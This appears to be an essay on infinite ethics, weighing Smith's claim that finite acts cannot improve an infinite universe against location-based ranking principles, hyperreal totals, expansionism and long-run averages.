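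This reply doesn't identify the mistake in Smith's argument, and Smith has an explanation of why people would feel certain that their acts matter even if those acts didn't. But that explanation isn't evidence that people are wrong. Smith still has to show that his premises are more credible than the belief that people have reason to help each other, which is hard to do for the claim that empty space has value.

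Knutzen then gives his own argument for something close to Smith's conclusion. The first part is that an infinite universe contains every physically possible finite history, because even the least likely arrangement of particles will turn up somewhere among infinitely many regions. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin had already argued in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* that every history with a non-zero probability occurs in infinitely many places. Somewhere, then, a duplicate of Gavrilo Princip doesn't shoot Archduke Franz Ferdinand's duplicate, and the First World War never happens. The second part is that nobody can affect which histories occur.

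Suppose that a woman called Ayumi needs help and you can easily give it. If you do, she is better off. But elsewhere some of your duplicates, perhaps a third, refuse to help hers. Your decision doesn't change that proportion, which Knutzen attributes to the laws of physics. You make a difference locally, to Ayumi and the people around her, but not to the moral quality of the world as a whole.

This argument doesn't require empty space to have value, and Knutzen takes no position on how value adds up. It therefore poses a problem even for some people who have good reasons to reject Smith's premises. But it assumes that the moral quality of the world depends only on which kinds of history occur and how often. If it also matters what happens to particular people, then helping Ayumi improves the world in one respect, since she gains and nobody, including her duplicates, loses.

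Philosophers had a similar debate about David Lewis's modal realism, the view that all possible worlds are as real as this one. Robert Adams objected that if every possible good and evil exists anyway, nothing anyone does seems to matter. Lewis replied that people care about what happens in their own world. The objection is stronger against Lewis than against an infinite universe, because on his view the whole collection of worlds could not have been different, whereas in an infinite universe Ayumi's region could have turned out differently. If you refuse, there is one more refusal in the universe and one fewer kindness, although infinitely many of each remain.

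### Why help Ayumi?

Knutzen has no doubt that you should help Ayumi, and asks which moral theories can explain why. This is hard for theories that judge acts only from what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called the point of view of the universe. From there, it doesn't seem to matter whether you are in a history where you help or one where you don't, because both exist. Similarly, if humanity dies out in the 22nd century in some histories and in the 567th in others, a theory that gives no location special importance has trouble explaining why anyone should care which history is theirs.

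Knutzen proposes that people should promote value "around here", which could mean the whole region they can affect. In practice this is close to Bostrom's causal rule. Bostrom regards his rule as a compromise for consequentialists, while Knutzen thinks any theory on which people should do good needs a limit like this if the universe is infinite.

Other reasons were already local. People have a right not to be enslaved or tortured, and Knutzen argues that respect for their dignity requires the same treatment however big the universe is. An infinite number of tortures elsewhere doesn't make one here any more acceptable. Attachments also give people reasons. In an example Knutzen takes from Knobe and colleagues, a father runs to comfort his crying daughter, and his reason doesn't change when he learns that other fathers and daughters exist in distant galaxies. Knutzen thinks such relationships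 and worthwhile projects also keep life meaningful, though perhaps less meaningful than if people could improve the world as a whole.

Attachments don't explain why you should help a stranger such as Ayumi. Respect for dignity explains this better, but it doesn't obviously explain why saving five strangers is better than saving one. To explain that, Knutzen would probably need the principle about promoting value around here.

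Smith could ask what makes local value matter. On his view, a unit of value counts the same in Ayumi's street as in a gas cloud a billion light years away. If value gives people reasons only by adding to the total, it gives them none in either place, because a finite amount cannot increase an infinite total. He already denies that anyone has dignity or a right to life, and he could explain the father's feelings as another product of evolution.

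But local value can give people reasons without being worth more than value elsewhere. A doctor treats the patient in front of her because she can help him, not because he is more valuable than a patient in another country. Likewise, you can help Ayumi but can't help her duplicates, and she will be better off if you do. Such a reason is compatible with Smith's premises about realism, addition and infinity. It conflicts only with his definition of moral indifference, which makes the total the sole test of whether an act matters. Consequentialists who want to keep the idea that right acts improve the whole world can't use this reply as it stands. They would have to show that a world where Ayumi gets help is better than one where she doesn't, even though the totals are the same.

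## Why equal totals need not mean equally good worlds

In 1997, Vallentyne and Kagan proposed comparing infinite worlds location by location instead of by their totals. If they are right, helping Ayumi can make the whole world better even though the total stays the same, so Smith's step from "same total" to "morally indifferent" fails.

### Comparing worlds location by location

The simplest principle of this kind is Pareto over locations. It ranks one world above another if it is at least as good at every location and better at some. Suppose every region of the universe has one unit of value, and someone can do a kindness worth five:

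With the kindness: 6, 1, 1, 1, 1, …

Without it: 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, …

Both rows add up to ℵ₀. But the first world is better in one place and worse in none, so it is better overall by the Pareto principle.

Pareto doesn't help when an act makes some places better and others worse. Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation*, imagines a choice between rescuing one person and rescuing five others, in a universe with infinitely many other people:

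Save one: 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, …

Save five: 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, …

Vallentyne and Kagan have a stronger principle for such cases, which Bostrom labels SBI1, for "strengthened basic idea". Of two worlds with the same locations, the first is better if one can enlarge any finite set of locations to a finite set in which the first world has more value, and still has more however many further locations one adds. In any finite set containing the first six people, saving the five is better by four lives. In the earlier example, the world with the kindness is better by five units in any finite set containing the first location.

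The original version also requires the lead to stay above some fixed amount. Suppose the differences between two worlds are +1, −1/2, −1/4, −1/8, … The first world leads in every finite set that includes the first location, but the total losses equal the gain. The extra condition stops the principle from ranking the first world higher.

Smith's realism makes it hard for him to reply that, if value adds up, a world's total settles how good it is. He thinks every region of space has objective value. If one region has five more units than it would otherwise have had, and no region has less, it is unclear what else a realist could require for the universe to be better. His choice of locations also makes the principle easy to apply, because the same cubes of space exist whatever anyone does. If people were the locations, a child who might never be born would be a location in only some worlds.

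The same reasoning applies to Smith's comparison of his life with his being dead. Being dead may have the larger total, but someone who can die at 80 or at 81 will be dead forever either way. The two worlds differ only in the extra year. With the earlier figures, the world with the longer life has 999,999 more units of value over every finite set of years that includes that year, so it is better, other things being equal.

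### An objection from impartiality

Smith has a better reply, which is that perhaps only the number of locations with each amount of value matters, not which locations they are. An infinite universe may contain infinitely many regions worth one unit and infinitely many worth six. The kindness moves one region from the first group to the second, but both groups stay the same size. The two worlds would then be equally good, which is similar to Knutzen's view that no choice changes the moral quality of the whole.

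Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, call this principle Unrestricted Anonymity. They point out that it conflicts even with the weak claim that a world is better if every location in it is better. A world might contain one person at every whole-number level of well-being, positive, negative and zero. If everyone gains one unit, there is still exactly one person at each level, so Unrestricted Anonymity implies that the world is no better.

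That is a lot to give up for impartiality. Wilkinson thinks impartiality requires only that swapping the values of finitely many locations leaves a world equally good. This requirement is enough to rule out favouring one's neighbours over distant strangers and is compatible with Pareto.

### When infinitely many locations differ

SBI1 ranks any two worlds that differ at finitely many locations, unless the gains and losses cancel out. It often fails when infinitely many differ. Bostrom gives the example of someone who lives for ever and could have either of these levels of well-being on successive days:

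First life: 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, …

Second life: 4, 0, 4, 0, 4, 0, …

The second life is better by one unit on odd days and worse by two on even days. Adding enough odd days to any finite set of days puts the second life ahead, and adding enough even days puts the first ahead, so SBI1 doesn't rank them. Vallentyne and Kagan's stronger principle, SBI2, uses the order of the days and compares the lives only over unbroken stretches. The first life contains more value in any such stretch of at least four days, so SBI2 ranks it higher.

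Bostrom's first criticism is that SBI2 makes a world's value depend on how people are arranged. Hilbert's Hotel is an imaginary hotel with infinitely many rooms. Suppose two out of every three rooms have a happy guest (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, …). The guests can swap rooms so that only one in three has a happy guest (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, …). Nobody has arrived, left or become less happy, yet the world is now worse according to SBI2. Classical utilitarians can hardly accept this, since they think it doesn't matter where happy people live.

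The criticism is weaker against someone who shares Smith's premises. If the rooms themselves have value, and a room is worth more with a happy guest in it, then rooms 2, 5, 8 and so on have lost value and no room has gained any. Applying the Pareto principle to locations is therefore enough to show that the world is worse. But Smith also gives value to organisms. The two worlds are equally good when judged guest by guest, so he would have to decide whether guests or rooms take priority.

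Wilkinson chooses places and times, because Pareto over persons has trouble with simple cases. Suppose an infinite number of people stand in a line, and you must let either every second person die (world A) or every fifth (world B). B seems clearly better. But both worlds have infinitely many survivors and infinitely many dead, which leaves a lot of room for rearranging people. Wilkinson constructs two further worlds, A′ and B′, that look exactly like A and B but have different people in some of the positions. He does it so that nobody is worse off in A′ than in B, or in B′ than would be fair to call an improvement on A: everyone in B′ does at most as well as in A. Some people do strictly better in A′ than in B, and some strictly worse in B′ than in A. By Pareto over persons, A′ is better than B, and A is better than B′. If B were better than A, then B′ would have to be better than A′, since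 the pairs look the same. That produces a circle:

B is better than A, which is better than B′, which is better than A′, which is better than B.

If we accept Pareto over persons and think that swapping identities in the same way in both worlds shouldn't change how the worlds rank, we have to give up the obvious verdict.

### Gaps in the ranking

Bostrom's second criticism is that even SBI2 leaves many pairs of worlds unranked. As Wilkinson reports, Zame and Lauwers showed that nobody can explicitly construct a ranking that covers every pair of worlds and respects both Pareto and impartiality between finitely many locations. Such rankings do exist in the abstract, and *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams* (2025) proves that some of them put one world strictly above the other in almost every pair. But a ranking that nobody can write down is useless for making decisions. *Maximal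 Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) shows that even abstract rankings must leave some pairs unranked if they obey Pareto and never change when one rearranges the people in both worlds in the same way.

These gaps don't help Smith's argument as long as people's acts change only finitely many locations. He claims that every possible act is morally indifferent, but in such cases SBI1 still ranks doing a kind act above not doing it.

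The third criticism is that a ranking shows which world is better but not by how much. Suppose one act is sure to produce a fairly good world, while another will produce either a better world or a worse one. To choose between them, people need to know how large the possible gain and loss are, as well as how likely. This too is mainly a problem for infinite differences. If an act changes finitely many locations, the changes add up to a finite number.

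Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, goes further and assigns different infinite totals to the two worlds. He uses the hyperreals, which extend the ordinary numbers to include infinitely large ones, and represents an endless sum by its running totals. Without the kindness, the running totals are 1, 2, 3, …, which define an infinite number that Ord calls ω. With the kindness, each running total is five higher (6, 7, 8, …), so the infinite total is ω + 5. In the hyperreals, ω + 5 is greater than ω, whereas ℵ₀ + 5 equals ℵ₀.

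Ord's method can also measure changes in some sums that have no clear total. The sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … can be positive or negative, depending on a technical choice in setting up the hyperreals. But adding 7 to one of the terms raises the sum by exactly 7, whatever the choice.

Ord accepts that there are ℵ₀ locations, but he regards the two kinds of infinite number as measuring different aspects of size. Smith therefore needs a reason to measure value with the kind that finite gains don't change. Ord's method also has a drawback, since running totals depend on the order of addition, and he says that it needs much more work before it fits a physically realistic universe.

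### Expansionism and relativity

Wilkinson's theory, expansionism, develops the idea behind SBI2. It compares worlds by adding up the value inside a growing sphere around a point in space and time. One world is better if its total eventually exceeds the other's and stays higher, whatever the starting point. Suppose one world has an endless row of happy lives at a single moment, and another has such a row at every later moment but none at the first. Each contains ℵ₀ happy lives, and each is better at infinitely many locations. But a growing sphere takes in the second world's lives much faster, so the second world is better according to expansionism.

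However, the spheres depend on measurements of distance and time. According to special relativity, observers in relative motion measure these differently and may disagree about which of two distant events came first. The theory does not single out any of these observers as the one at rest.

Wilkinson illustrates the problem with a planet called Erid, whose inhabitants will go on having equally happy lives for ever. A spacecraft's visit would set the planet drifting very slightly, without making anyone better or worse off. For an observer at rest relative to the undisturbed planet, the drifting one moves further and further away, so the growing spheres reach its lives later and the undisturbed world comes out better. An observer moving with the drifting planet would get the opposite result.

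If both observers were right, an agent could change which world is better by speeding up. If a ranking required all observers to agree, expansionism could not compare two worlds that differ only in a slight drift. Wilkinson instead replaces ordinary distance with the spacetime interval s, which all observers measure alike:

s² = Δx² + Δy² + Δz² − Δt²

The first three terms are distances in space and the last is a length of time, in units that make the speed of light equal to 1. Because of the minus sign, points very far apart can have a small interval between them. The region within a given interval of a point is therefore infinitely large and may contain infinite value. But an agent can affect only what lies in their future light cone. If the regions are measured from a point in the agent's past, each overlaps that cone in a finite volume, so the outcomes of the agent's options can differ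 in value by only a finite amount within each region. This method works in the flat spacetime of special relativity. Wilkinson expects a similar one to work in most realistic curved spacetimes, but hasn't proved it.

The dispute makes no difference to a single act of kindness with no further effects, because every observer's spheres eventually include the place where it happens. From then on, the total inside each sphere is five higher in the kinder world.

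### Acts with endless effects

If life continues forever, the effects of real acts may never end. Wilkinson, borrowing an example from Hilary Greaves, describes someone who helps an elderly person across a busy road. This briefly delays several drivers, who delay others. One of them conceives a child that evening at a slightly different moment, so a different child is born. That child's life affects when other people conceive their own children, and so on.

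Suppose the act does some good at first and then causes an endless series of random gains and losses. The running difference between the two worlds' totals behaves like a gambler's winnings in an endless series of fair bets. However far ahead the gambler starts, the winnings are certain to return to zero again and again. Neither world's total stays ahead permanently, so simple expansionism can't rank them.

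Wilkinson proposes weighing each lead by its size and duration, and argues that one world is then practically certain to come out better. But his argument shows only that the accumulated lead is unlikely to be small at any given late stage. The lead can still swing between ever larger positive and negative amounts, as it does in an endless series of fair bets.

If Schwitzgebel and Barandes (2024) are right that almost any act eventually causes almost everything, the problem would affect almost every act. Each act would have infinitely many good and infinitely many bad effects, and the sum of the differences it makes would be undefined for the same reason that a mixed world has no total. Smith still couldn't conclude that the worlds with and without the act are equally good. If they were, adding five units of value to one would make it better than the other, but two worlds that can't be ranked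 may remain unrankable after such an addition. This result would still be no more welcome than Smith's to people who want to make the world better.

Tarsney and Wilkinson argue that people can usually ignore effects they can't predict. They compare options by the probability of each amount of value at each location, so any location with the same probabilities under both options drops out. The speed of light and the eventual heat death of the universe, after which ordinary life is impossible, probably limit the predictable effects of most acts to a finite region. On some cosmological models, random fluctuations will still produce conscious brains after that, and an act today could change which brains appear. But nobody has evidence that helping someone across the road makes a happy brain more likely at any particular place and time. Those locations therefore drop out, and helping is the better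 option even if nobody can rank the worlds that actually result.

The exceptions involve infinite effects that people can predict to some degree. Humanity's descendants might create new universes, or build computers that can run infinitely many minds. If so, anything that makes humanity more likely to survive changes the probabilities of what happens at infinitely many locations. If everyone in the resulting population would be happy, raising the chance of its existence from 50 to 51 per cent is clearly an improvement. If infinitely many would be happy and infinitely many miserable, Tarsney and Wilkinson's principles don't determine whether raising that chance is better. A similar problem arises for people who treat their own choices as evidence of what their duplicates elsewhere will choose.

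Writers usually treat the conclusion that no real option is better than any other as a reason to reject a theory. Tarsney and Wilkinson mention Smith in a footnote as the exception, but don't discuss his argument further, and Wilkinson's two papers on expansionism don't cite him. An unsigned 2018 conference abstract, *Infinite, invariant, impartial consequentialism*, lists Smith's chapter without discussing it. The abstract does say that the version of expansionism it proposes gives definite answers in Almeida's dilemmas.

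### Ranking worlds by their average

*Population ethics in an infinite universe* (Pivato 2023) argues for ranking infinite worlds by their long-run average well-being. For people in a numbered list, this is the limit of the average over the first N people as N grows, and for people spread through space and time, it is the limit of the average over everyone within a certain distance of a central point as that distance grows.

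This handles some of the cases that defeat SBI1. The immortal's two possible lives have averages of 2.5 and 2, and the two arrangements of Hilbert's Hotel have averages of 2/3 and 1/3. Because the averages are ordinary numbers, one can also multiply them by probabilities. But some worlds have no long-run average. In the series 0, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1, 1, …, where the runs of equal numbers keep doubling in length, the average swings between 0 and about 1/3 forever.

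But finite acts make no difference to the average. The kindness adds 5/N to it, and saving a billion lives worth a million units each would add 10¹⁵/N, but both amounts approach zero as N grows.

*The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (2025) describes another way to reach the same average. One weights each generation slightly less than the one before, takes the weighted average, and lets the discount shrink towards zero. At a discount of 1 per cent per generation, five extra units for the first generation add 0.05 to the weighted average. At 0.01 per cent they add 0.0005, and in the limit they add nothing.

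Someone who ranked worlds only by their averages would therefore agree with Smith that a finite act never makes the world better or worse. They could avoid this by using local differences to break ties. They would still compare endless patterns by their averages, but when two worlds had the same average, the one in which Ayumi gets help would be better.
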